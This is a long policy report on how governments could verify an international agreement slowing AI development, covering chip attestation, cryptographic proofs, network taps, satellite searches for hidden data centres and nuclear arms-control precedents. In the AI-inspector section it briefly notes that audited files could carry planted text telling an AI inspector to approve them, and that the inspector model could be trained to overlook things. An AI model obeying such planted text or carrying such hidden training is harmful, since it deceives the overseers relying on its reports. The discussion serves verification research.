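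Simple meters could be among the easier devices to add to a data centre, and they reveal much less than a tap. But the methods for interpreting their readings are unfinished, and the readings will always have a margin of error that could conceal a small job. Metering is therefore more promising for a limit that can tolerate some undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart also doubt, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), that measurements such as power use could reliably show what a chip was doing if a government was trying to disguise it.

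### Chips that report on themselves

The AI chips could produce some of the evidence themselves, an approach known as attestation. A security feature called secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved software. The approved software could then use a secret key stored in the chip to sign certificates that record which model, code and data produced a result. This could give inspectors more detail than any device outside the chip.

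Some of the technology exists. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on their secret data without revealing it to one another. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

The main weakness is that a rival government might break the chip's security and forge the certificates. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after the chip is made, so fixing them could mean replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for four million chips at $30,000 each. China would also have to trust certificates from American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust those from Huawei's.

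### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An AI company could use one to prove that a particular reply came from an approved model without showing anyone the model's weights. If the computation needed for such proofs fell far enough, Cankaya would replace the audit room and its three clusters with them.

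These proofs still take a lot of computing time. In one experiment Cankaya cites, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Proving only a sample of requests would make this less of an obstacle. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If a site with 200,000 chips handled 17 billion requests a day, that would cover one request in 1.6 million. If none of the day's proofs failed, a verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the requests had broken the rules.

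Current proofs usually reveal the model's architecture (the general plan of its layers), which companies may consider secret. They also use whole numbers instead of the rounded decimals AI chips use, so matching a chip's results exactly would require simulating its arithmetic inside the proof, which takes a lot of computation. A proof covers only the job it describes, so inspectors would still need the taps to confirm that no other job had run.

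### AI inspectors

Ordinary software can check whether a model is on an approved list, but a rule on automated research would require judging the purpose of a piece of work, which such software would struggle to do. An AI inspector could read the records in the audit room, follow up anything strange and report only a single word. Inspectors could then erase its memory, which they can't do with a person.

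Cankaya describes an early demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude used readings such as power use and temperature to judge whether chips had been training or running a model, and how large the model was. A separate system, Agentic Witnessing, lets an AI auditor read private files but limits its answers to true, false, unsure or error.

Neither experiment shows that an AI inspector would be reliable against a government trying to deceive it. The files might contain text instructing the inspector to approve them. The two sides would also have to agree on which model to use and be confident that nobody had trained it to overlook certain things. AI inspectors are probably the least mature of these methods, though they could improve quickly as AI does.

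### Human inspectors

Checks carried out by people could start soonest. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none are removed. Baker and colleagues also suggest interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers. They found 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A government would struggle to keep that many people quiet, although it could give a forbidden project to a small group of loyal staff. That group could become even smaller as AI does more of the research.

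The American inspectors outside the Russian missile factory at Votkinsk show how far human inspection can go without exposing everything inside. They worked under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles. The factory was still allowed to make a longer-range missile that looked partly like a banned one, so the inspectors had to tell the two apart at the gate, without watching the workers build them. Harack, Trager and colleagues say in *Verification for International AI Governance* that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War eventually made this treaty possible.

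A network tap applies the same idea to data leaving a sealed group of chips. Unlike a missile, though, a model's weights can be smuggled past a guard, because they fit on a small drive. An inspector walking past a rack of servers also can't see what the servers are computing. Human inspectors are good at counting chips and catching tampering, but much worse at checking what the chips have done.

### Three assessments of how ready this is

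Scher and Thiergart reviewed earlier research and talked to experts about three tasks: finding AI chips, confirming that known chips were not doing a large training run, and checking that a safety test used the right model. They concluded that the vast majority of methods needed years of research, but they thought governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because inspections can often replace missing technology.

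Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They looked for ways to check work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, and arranged them in six layers:

- security features inside the chips
- network taps
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

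Each layer could verify an agreement by itself if fully developed. The three that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that governments will be able to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Six layers may give less protection than one would expect. If three independent methods each missed 20% of violations, all three together would miss 0.8%. But taps and sensors would both need trusted computers to analyse what they collect, so someone who compromised those computers could defeat both. Baker and colleagues also warn that a system is only as strong as its weakest part. A perfect check on declared sites would not help if a government could train the same model at an undeclared one, which intelligence agencies would have to find.

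The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's report, by Harack, Trager and more than 20 others, deliberately assumes difficult conditions for verification: developers can spread training over small, distant sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and an agreement may have to cover even secret military and intelligence work. Under these conditions, Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan involves adding special-purpose equipment to data centres and building a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, to run confidential checks.

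The first and last of these reports seem to contradict each other about what is possible now, partly because they expect different levels of intrusion. Scher and Thiergart imagine governments alarmed enough to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Harack and colleagues want a system that could also protect military secrets. A near-term slowdown agreement would therefore need either very intrusive inspections or an exemption for the most sensitive sites, and an exemption could be a serious loophole.

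The reports also differ on how small a site must be for inspectors to ignore it. Baker and colleagues focus on sites with thousands of chips, partly to avoid interfering with ordinary users, while Harack and colleagues think small data centres need checking too. The answer depends on the limit an agreement sets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets its threshold at 16 H100s, which would require checks on far smaller sites than Baker and colleagues set out to cover.

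### What has changed since

The main change in 2026 was a move away from trying to build a chip that both governments trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposed taps in which each side's processor checks the other's hashes. If one side had rigged its processor, the hashes would not match. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's audit room uses the same principle.

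Another 2026 paper, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, relaxes the need for a perfect match. Inspectors would measure how well a permitted computation predicts each piece of a site's output. The better the prediction, the less room there is to hide the results of a secret job in the output. Even with small mismatches, inspectors could then calculate a limit on how much data an operator could smuggle out.

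These designs answer some of the objections in the earlier reports, but the engineering is well behind. *Fides*, which presents an open-source test version of a tap for monitoring inference, summarises a progress report from Amodo Design, which is building prototypes for the approach in Plan A. Four of the necessary projects were active, six had not started, seven were not on track and one was uncertain. (*Fides* gives the total as 17, but these figures add up to 18.) The five-year estimate may now be a little too long for designing these systems, but there is not yet much evidence that it is wrong for building them.

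### Secrets and security holes

Every useful check gives a person or machine access to information that the operator wants to hide. Both sides already fear spies, and the monitoring equipment can give spies and saboteurs a new way into the data centre.

One reply is to use hardware that both sides have inspected. They could agree on a simple, published design, watch the factory make it, and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. This is reasonable for a glass fibre splitter, which has no electronics to rig, but much less reassuring for a processor. Cankaya cites researchers who altered a chip's behaviour by changing only tiny impurities in the silicon, a change that would be nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but have succeeded only with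 very simple chips.

Another reply is to keep the checking equipment separate from the AI chips. Designers can then make it as simple and secure as possible without slowing the chips down, and governments don't have to replace millions of chips to start using it. The operator can also split the tap's outgoing cable to see every bit the inspectors receive. But any device attached to a secure site gives attackers another target. A device could, for example, hide a message in the timing of its signals, so the operator would pass its output through equipment that changes the timing.

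The last reply is to restrict what information leaves the audit room. Nuclear researchers have built systems that measure the radiation from a warhead and give inspectors only a yes or no, so they never see details of its design. The audit room would work in much the same way.

Even yes-or-no answers can leak information. If a rigged device could set the answers freely, 300 a day would carry 300 bits, or about 14 kilobytes a year. That is far too slow to steal a model's weights, but enough to copy a 256-bit encryption key in a day. Comparing the clusters' results prevents most of this, because the operator's own cluster would detect a false answer and block it. Each blocked answer can still leak one bit, since the inspectors can see that nothing arrived. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

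These precautions would make theft much harder, and they might satisfy a company running an ordinary commercial service. An army is less likely to accept them, because it would still have to put its data in a room with a computer the other government had supplied, and trust an arrangement that nobody has yet attacked in a realistic test.

Governments could also limit what a site can do, which would reduce the need to monitor its activity. Scher and Thiergart suggest sealing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group but only a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text for customers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. Inspectors would need to examine the cables regularly but wouldn't need the company's code. This would suit a cap on large training runs but do little to limit automated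 research, because the AI agents doing that research could also work over the slow connection.

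## How intelligence agencies could find undeclared computing

Even perfect checks on declared data centres would miss a training run at a secret site. Baker and colleagues expect a government planning to cheat to choose the route with the lowest risk of being caught. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation at a declared site but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, the government would build a hidden site and face a 20% chance of being caught.

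Intelligence agencies are the ones to search for hidden sites mainly because they don't need the other government's permission. Arms-control specialists use the term "national technical means" for a state's own ways of watching another from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. International inspectorates have few such means. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. Letting an international body do its own spying would also expose its members to new risks.

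IFP expects that if governments reach an agreement before engineers finish the tools for declared sites, intelligence agencies will probably have to do much of the work of certifying compliance.

### What satellites can see

Large data centres are fairly easy to recognise from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what analysts look for in commercial satellite images at a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. It covers sites that draw at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW). The main hall is usually a very large building with a flat, often pale roof. Near it are an electrical substation, rows of backup generators and, at many sites, cooling towers with big round fans. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

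Photographs show much less about what is inside. The study mentions the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that analysts can't easily work out from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that satellites can distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Infrared cameras could at least help show that a suspected site is operating, because chips that run day and night keep a building within a narrow range of temperatures.

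*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how detection gets harder as sites get smaller. A building with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but typically has an array of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket.

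| Chips (H100s) | Approximate power | What stands out from above | Chance of detection if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 100–150 MW | A campus with its own substation and extensive cooling | Very good |
| **10,000** | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | Good |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | Ordinary commercial coolers | Poor |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since the equipment fits in a 12-metre container | Close to zero |

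The evidence for the 10,000-chip limit is thin because it comes from one experiment, in which software written by the researcher Joshua Clymer searched satellite images for data centres. It recognised every one above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. False alarms are another problem. If a country had 100,000 large industrial buildings and the software wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 sites.

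A government that wanted to hide a site would also disguise it. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The government could build a site underground, although Scher and Thiergart note that agencies already have ways of detecting underground construction. It could also add a secret room to a declared data centre. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which checks a facility's design and visits it during construction.

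The seabed is a less likely hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that power and cooling for 100,000 chips would be manageable underwater but repairs would not. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, 50,000 chips would have about one interruption an hour, and many common repairs require a technician to unplug a part or clean a cable. Once the site was running, heat sensors would probably miss it except in shallow, calm water. Agencies would have a better chance of detecting it during construction, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables.

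### Electricity records

Data centres use a lot of power at a steady rate, while most commercial buildings use less at night. An analyst with a utility's records could therefore pick out suspicious customers, though aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW.

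A 10 MW customer would stand out in a utility's records enough to investigate, but the records would not show whether it was running AI. An agency looking for 1 MW sites would have far more customers to check. A foreign agency would also have to steal the records or persuade the utility to share them, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

### Counting chips

Analysts can also start from the factories and trace where the chips went. Only a few companies make advanced chips or the machines that print them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that frontier chips need. Under an agreement, governments could give each new chip an identity number and register its owner and location until it is destroyed.

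Inspectors could check a registry with few visits. If 5% of registered chips were not where the registry placed them, inspectors who looked for 60 chips chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But the sample can't include chips that were never registered. To detect those, analysts have to estimate how many chips a country has made or bought and subtract the number registered. If their estimate could be wrong by 5%, they couldn't tell a hidden stock of that size from an error.

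For a country with one million chips, 5% is 50,000. At the speed assumed earlier for training runs, 50,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. An agency would have to discover the run before it finished for the discovery to matter. If officials then needed 30 days to confirm the report and decide what to do, the agency would have only the first four weeks to find the run. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have almost no time, because the same chips could complete a run of that size in 14 hours.

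The agency's best opportunity is therefore before the run starts. If it had a 10% chance each month of noticing the site, its chance over the two months of training would be 19%. If it could also watch 18 months of construction, its chance over the whole period would be about 88%.

Public records of AI chips are not yet complete enough to find undeclared computing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for the location of just 15%. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million but would still leave about a million. Those million chips, close to 5% of the world's stock,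 could complete a 10²⁶ run in under three days. The figure of one million is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and there is no evidence that anyone has built one that large.

Better tracking of new chips would make the search easier over time. If no new chips could reach a hidden site after an agreement began, agencies would only have to look for older chips, which gradually fail. But better algorithms would make the agencies' job harder by making the remaining chips more useful.

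### Smuggled, rented and scattered chips

Sales records can be misleading about where a chip is and who uses it. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese organisations obtain advanced technology through legal and illegal channels. A smuggler might sell chips through a front company in a third country, and the records would then end with a buyer that no longer has them. An agency would need customs data, an informant or intercepted messages to trace the chips further.

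Rented computing is harder to classify because nobody has to move a chip. The committee also found that China uses cloud services to get around American chip controls. The chips could be at their registered location, with a legitimate foreign owner, while a Chinese developer trains a model on them from another country. An agreement would have to specify whose limit such a run counts against. It would also need the cooperation of countries that host large data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, which they are likely to notice before a foreign inspector does.

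A developer could also split a training run among many small sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), revisits the 16-chip registration threshold in MIRI's draft treaty because of this risk. Hiding 50,000 chips in clusters of 16 would take 3,125 sites, each needing power, a network connection and somebody to look after it.

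Each extra site gives an agency another chance to discover undeclared chips. If 50,000 chips were spread over 50 sites and the agency had a 5% chance of finding each site, it would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. This assumes the chances are independent, which they might not be if the same disguise worked everywhere. And a single site with 1,000 chips might look like a minor breach by one company even if it was part of a national programme. Investigators would have to trace its network connections or question its staff to find the other sites.

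### Intercepted messages, informants and whistleblowers

Satellites may miss a small building, but the people who run it still have to communicate. Signals intelligence could pick up a conversation about a secret cluster of any size, and hackers might find records of it on a company's computers. The public knows very little about how well these methods would work. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the smallest cluster they could detect, and the agencies that could make such an estimate have good reasons to keep it secret.

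Informants and whistleblowers could also expose a hidden data centre, since chip suppliers, electricians and construction crews may all know something about it, even if few of them know its purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read parts of what their employer has declared, so they can spot omissions. The employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them, and could receive rewards for accurate reports.

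Such a programme would need legal protection for whistleblowers in both countries, because an engineer who told a rival government about a secret military computer would normally risk a long prison sentence. The agreement could require each side not to prosecute people for reports made through an agreed office, but potential whistleblowers might not believe the promise. Baker and colleagues suggest that, as AI takes over more of the research, developers could be required to train it to refuse to help with violations and to report them. However, a government could remove this behaviour or never add it.

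### Military and intelligence computing

The hardest sites to account for are those that armies and intelligence services already keep secret for other reasons. An agency might find such a site and still be unable to tell whether its computers were analysing satellite photographs or training a forbidden model. Cankaya points out that an agreement with no military exemption especially needs checks that can withstand a determined adversary. Negotiators would have three main options.

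**Exempting military sites** is the easiest option to negotiate but damages confidence the most, because a government could move a forbidden project to an army base. The other side would have to rely on its spies to detect the move.

Each government could **declare the total number of chips** at its secret sites without saying where they are. The rival would compare that total with its own estimate of how many chips were missing from the civilian registry, so the check would be only as accurate as the estimate. To ensure that a 10²⁶-operation training run would take at least a year, the total would have to stay below about 7,900 chips, and both armed forces would probably want many more. The declaration would limit how much a secret project could do but would not show what it was doing.

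One option is **managed access**, which under the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host protect secrets during an inspection, for instance by covering equipment or removing papers. At a military data centre, inspectors might count the chips and examine the outside cables without seeing any data. This would give the most confidence of the three options, especially if the cables were too slow for training across several sites, but it would also reveal the site's location and size. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI equipment away from sensitive sites where possible, which would make such visits less risky.

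A workable agreement might combine the last two options by allowing each side a small total amount of secret computing and requiring managed access to anything above it. Its designers would still have to decide how to treat military work in commercial data centres, since exempting it would create a loophole at sites that inspectors already visit.

### Agencies that spy and certify

IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies monitor foreign computing and help certify that a rival is complying. It also wants the CIA, the National Security Agency and the FBI to collect more intelligence on Chinese AI companies, including their executives, leading researchers and computer systems. The two jobs are difficult to separate, though IFP does not describe this as a conflict of interest. An agency that broke into a laboratory's network to look for a banned training run could also copy the laboratory's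 methods, and Beijing would have no way of knowing the agency's purpose.

Inspectors would arouse the same suspicion, with some justification. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Chinese officials therefore have reason to wonder whether American inspectors are spying, and American officials would wonder the same about Chinese inspectors.

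The conflict also affects what an agency does with evidence of cheating. Publishing an intercepted call could expose the source, so the agency might prefer to say nothing. If its government made the accusation without the evidence, other countries would have to take it on trust. Challenge inspections could help, because a government could demand to visit a building without explaining why it was suspicious. Inspecting some randomly chosen sites as well would further protect the source.

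Baker and colleagues discuss giving the final judgement to a third party, which both sides might trust more. A third party would take longer to set up and depend on national agencies for intelligence, as the IAEA does. As a compromise, a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. When the evidence was ambiguous, the office could ask for an explanation, then investigate further or demand closer checks before its government considered penalties.

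### What carries over from nuclear arms control

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, such as reconnaissance satellites, or deliberately conceal things from them. The two countries thereby accepted satellite reconnaissance, which had been a grievance, as part of the agreement.

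A similar promise would suit large data centres. If an agreement banned disguised or underground AI sites, an agency that found one would have evidence of a violation even if it didn't know what the chips there were doing. The ban would be less useful for clusters of a few hundred chips, because a small cluster in an ordinary office building doesn't need a disguise.

The Cold War precedent is weaker for determining a site's purpose. Inspectors could use neutron readings to tell a banned missile from a similar permitted one, but a trained model gives off no comparable signal, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state's own methods can show broadly how a rival is investing in computing and power but are of limited use for learning what the computers do.

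Missiles also stayed in service for years, which gave analysts time to correct a bad count. A secret training run could finish in weeks, and destroying the chips afterwards would not undo the training.

### What China could see, and what it has said

Some of the search would be easier for China than for the United States. American companies announce many of their data centres, local authorities publish permits, and independent researchers post satellite images with coordinates. China also has its own reconnaissance satellites. American analysts have fewer public records and many sites to follow. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the private intelligence firm Strider and the Washington think tank SCSP, cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024.

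The accounting would be harder for Beijing. The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, by IFP's estimate, so the same percentage error could leave ten times as much unaccounted for. If China couldn't trace 5% of an American stock of ten million chips, those 500,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ run in less than six days. Beijing might insist on a smaller percentage error for the United States than for itself, or on a cap on the number of untraced chips.

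Chinese officials have said very little in public about how they would look for undeclared American computing or which American methods they would tolerate. China accepts international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it was never a party to the US–Soviet treaties that made national technical means an accepted practice. In unofficial talks, Chinese experts have been wary of inspections of AI models, which is weak evidence of what Beijing would think about satellites or a chip registry. American negotiators could learn more by asking about those separately.

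## DARPA, national laboratories and joint experiments

Evidence from satellites, chip registries and network taps would settle a dispute only if both governments trusted the instruments that produced it. The United States has built instruments for checking on a rival before, and its nuclear weapons scientists have worked on some of them with Soviet and Chinese colleagues. The earliest of these projects belonged to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon research agency now called DARPA. IFP wants DARPA to build such instruments for AI.

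### Project Vela

In 1959, President Eisenhower directed ARPA to develop ways of detecting nuclear tests, four years before there was a treaty to verify. According to Defense Media Network, he wanted a test ban partly because of bad publicity from a 1954 test that had exposed Marshall Islanders to radiation, and partly because he hoped to improve relations with Moscow. The programme, Project Vela, had three parts. Vela Hotel put detectors in space, Vela Sierra put them on the ground, and Vela Uniform used seismometers to look for underground explosions.

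Nuclear tests in space were hard to detect. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which developed sensors for the satellites, explains that the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons from an explosion spread out quickly, so a distant blast looks dim. The atmosphere also blocks them from reaching instruments on the ground. A country might even hide a test behind the Moon. One expert panel considered explosions up to 300 million kilometres away, about twice the distance to the Sun.

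Sandia Lab News reports that the Air Force oversaw the design, manufacture and launch of the Vela satellites, while the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the weapons laboratories, supplied the instruments. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, and the first pair of satellites reached orbit that October, according to Grey Dynamics' *Project Vela and "the Incident"*. DARPA's *Vela* puts the launch three days after the signing, which doesn't fit the other dates. The satellites had a design life of six months. A U.S. Space Force history records that the least successful of the original satellites lasted ten times as long, and that operators switched off the last of the advanced satellites in 1984.

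The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could check from outside the other's territory. It allowed underground tests, leaving them for later, because seismometers could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake and Washington and Moscow had failed to agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. A slowdown agreement that relied on today's tools might have a similar gap, with limits on large, visible data centres and none on AI-run research.

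The Vela satellites also showed that a good instrument may not settle whether a nuclear test took place. On 22 September 1979 one of them recorded a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean south of Africa. A panel of scientists convened by the White House concluded that it was probably not a nuclear test, but many American intelligence analysts thought it was.

IFP cites Vela as the precedent for a DARPA programme on AI verification. Vela supports the case for starting early, but it is a poor precedent for winning a rival's trust. The satellites belonged to the United States and monitored from outside, so the Soviet Union never had to install them or believe their readings. A network tap would have to sit inside a Chinese data centre, and Chinese officials would need to be sure it wasn't spying on them.

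### The joint experiment of 1988

A closer precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured two nuclear explosions together. The two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had still not ratified it in 1988, largely because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The same bomb shakes the ground more in some kinds of rock than in others. The American government estimated that a seismic measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, so a legal test of 150 kilotons might look like an illegal one of 300.

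Washington preferred a method called CORRTEX. Before a test, technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole near the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, while a recorder on the surface sends pulses down the cable and times the echoes from the crushed end. If the pulses travel at speed *v* and an echo returns after time *t*, the remaining cable is *vt*/2 long. Technicians can work out how powerful the explosion was from how fast the cable shortens. CORRTEX required foreigners with instruments at the test site, and Moscow preferred to rely on seismometers.

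The two governments settled the argument by trying both methods in both countries. Soviet scientists helped measure an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists helped measure a Soviet one at the test site in Kazakhstan on 14 September. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) reproduces a photograph of the two countries' flags flying side by side on the tower in Nevada.

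In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site. This showed, before either government had to ask officially, that Moscow would tolerate foreign instruments in a very sensitive place.

After the experiment, negotiators finished new rules for checking compliance with the treaty, which came into force in December 1990. To guard against rigged equipment, the rules required visitors to bring two identical sets. The host chose which one they would use and could examine the other. A visitor who wanted to hide a spying device would have had to put it in both sets and risk the host finding it.

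By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, so the United States never used CORRTEX on a Soviet explosion under the treaty. The contacts between the scientists proved more useful, because when the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons scientists who already knew each other could start working together to protect Russia's nuclear material.

Much of this could be repeated with AI. Engineers from both countries could attach their own taps and meters to the same small cluster, run an agreed training job, and see whether their readings matched. The comparison is weaker on cheating. Both governments had already accepted the 150-kiloton limit and needed to know how well they could measure it, whereas an AI operator could change the software between checks.

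### The exchange with China's weapons laboratory

American scientists have also worked on verification with China. In the mid-1990s, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, began an exchange with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The two sides kept to unclassified subjects, such as verifying arms control agreements and protecting and tracking nuclear material. The most tangible result was a 1998 demonstration in Beijing of equipment for guarding and accounting for such material.

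The exchange ended the next year. In May 1999 a House committee led by Christopher Cox published a report that accused China of stealing American warhead designs and described scientific contacts as one of the ways China gathered information. That same month, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake, and Beijing suspended its arms control talks with the United States. Suspicion also fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist. Prosecutors charged him with 59 offences and kept him in solitary confinement for months, then dropped all but one charge in a plea deal.

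The technical work had been going reasonably well, so the failure was political. Panda and James McKeon argue that politics, both at home and abroad, has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification more broadly, although the necessary technology has sometimes been lacking too. Engineers in an AI exchange would remember the Lee case. To survive a spy scandal, the programme would need written rules on what participants may share, agreed by both governments beforehand, so that scientists could show they had followed them.

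The two countries later resumed cooperation in a safer field and built a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, which opened in 2016. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported in October that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites, amid concern about China's growing arsenal. If the visits happen, their rules could serve as a model for a first visit to a data centre.

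*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper on the website of Sandia National Laboratories, suggested building on the 2024 agreement about nuclear weapons with an official dialogue on military uses of AI.

### What DARPA is doing on AI now

DARPA's main public programme on AI safety has a different purpose. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced a joint effort with the National Science Foundation (NSF), in close collaboration with CAISI, to make AI reliable enough for national security. Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies helped to choose the problems at a workshop in January. University teams will do the research, with access to the companies' computing power and models. The list contains 15 problems, which the agencies will revise every six months, in three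 areas:

- **Interpretability** is about understanding why a model behaves as it does. One problem is to find which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision, so that operators can predict what it will do under stress.
- **Control** is about keeping a system within the limits its operator sets. Researchers would design a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, on the assumption that the agent inside it may not be trustworthy.
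- **Adversarial robustness** means that a system goes on working properly while somebody deliberately attacks it.

A second programme, CLARA, is about high-assurance AI. It combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning, so that people can check how a system reached its conclusion.

Both programmes help the owner of an AI system find out whether it behaves as intended. The owner can open every file and has no reason to fake the results. Checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement is different, because the rival holds the evidence and may be cheating. A method that reads a model's internal workings helps little if the operator can show the inspector the wrong model.

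Some of the research could still be useful for both. One of the control problems in DARPA's *AI Forge* report is keeping a complete record of where each part of an AI system came from, with digital signatures to reveal changes. Its first question for anyone about to deploy a system is "What exactly is running?", which an inspector at a data centre would also ask. The report suggests statistical auditing of an agent's actions because checking every action would be too slow, and recomputation uses samples for a similar reason. DARPA has also funded research on zero-knowledge proofs through its SIEVE programme.

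None of these programmes is meant to check on a foreign government's AI. IFP recommended that DARPA set up a programme for AI verification, which suggests that DARPA had no public one in August 2026. It could have a classified one, but secret work would do little to reassure China.

### The Institute for Progress's plan

According to IFP, no organisation is responsible for having verification tools ready if governments suddenly need them. It wants CAISI and the AI industry to lead a new AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which would decide what needs checking and by when, give grants to engineering teams and advise American diplomats. Philanthropists could set it up without the government, but IFP thinks government involvement will probably be crucial. It argues that the leading companies may not cooperate closely unless the government takes the lead, and that officials know better than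 engineers which claims an international agreement would have to check.

IFP proposes giving CAISI at least $84 million a year for this and its other work, over five times its present budget. CAISI may find it harder to recruit staff than to get funding. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting on verifying AI development attended by more than 100 researchers and engineers. IFP's estimate that barely 50 people work in the field could still be right, because the workshop also covered commercial uses and many attendees probably work mainly on other things.

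Equipment is the next bottleneck. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. AIVEC would ask AI companies and cloud providers to donate hardware for shared testbeds, where engineers could tamper with their inventions and break them. A company is unlikely to allow such tests in a data centre that serves paying customers.

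IFP suggests prizes for problems with a clear answer, such as working out from power readings whether chips are training a model. A sponsor pays only if somebody succeeds.

The most original proposal is a contest to build and defeat verification systems. Teams, which might include national AI institutes and companies, would submit systems, and judges would choose the best. Each winning team would get a budget to develop its equipment and a small cluster drawing less than a megawatt. The teams would then make mock agreements about how to use their clusters. They would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, and for proving that another team had broken one.

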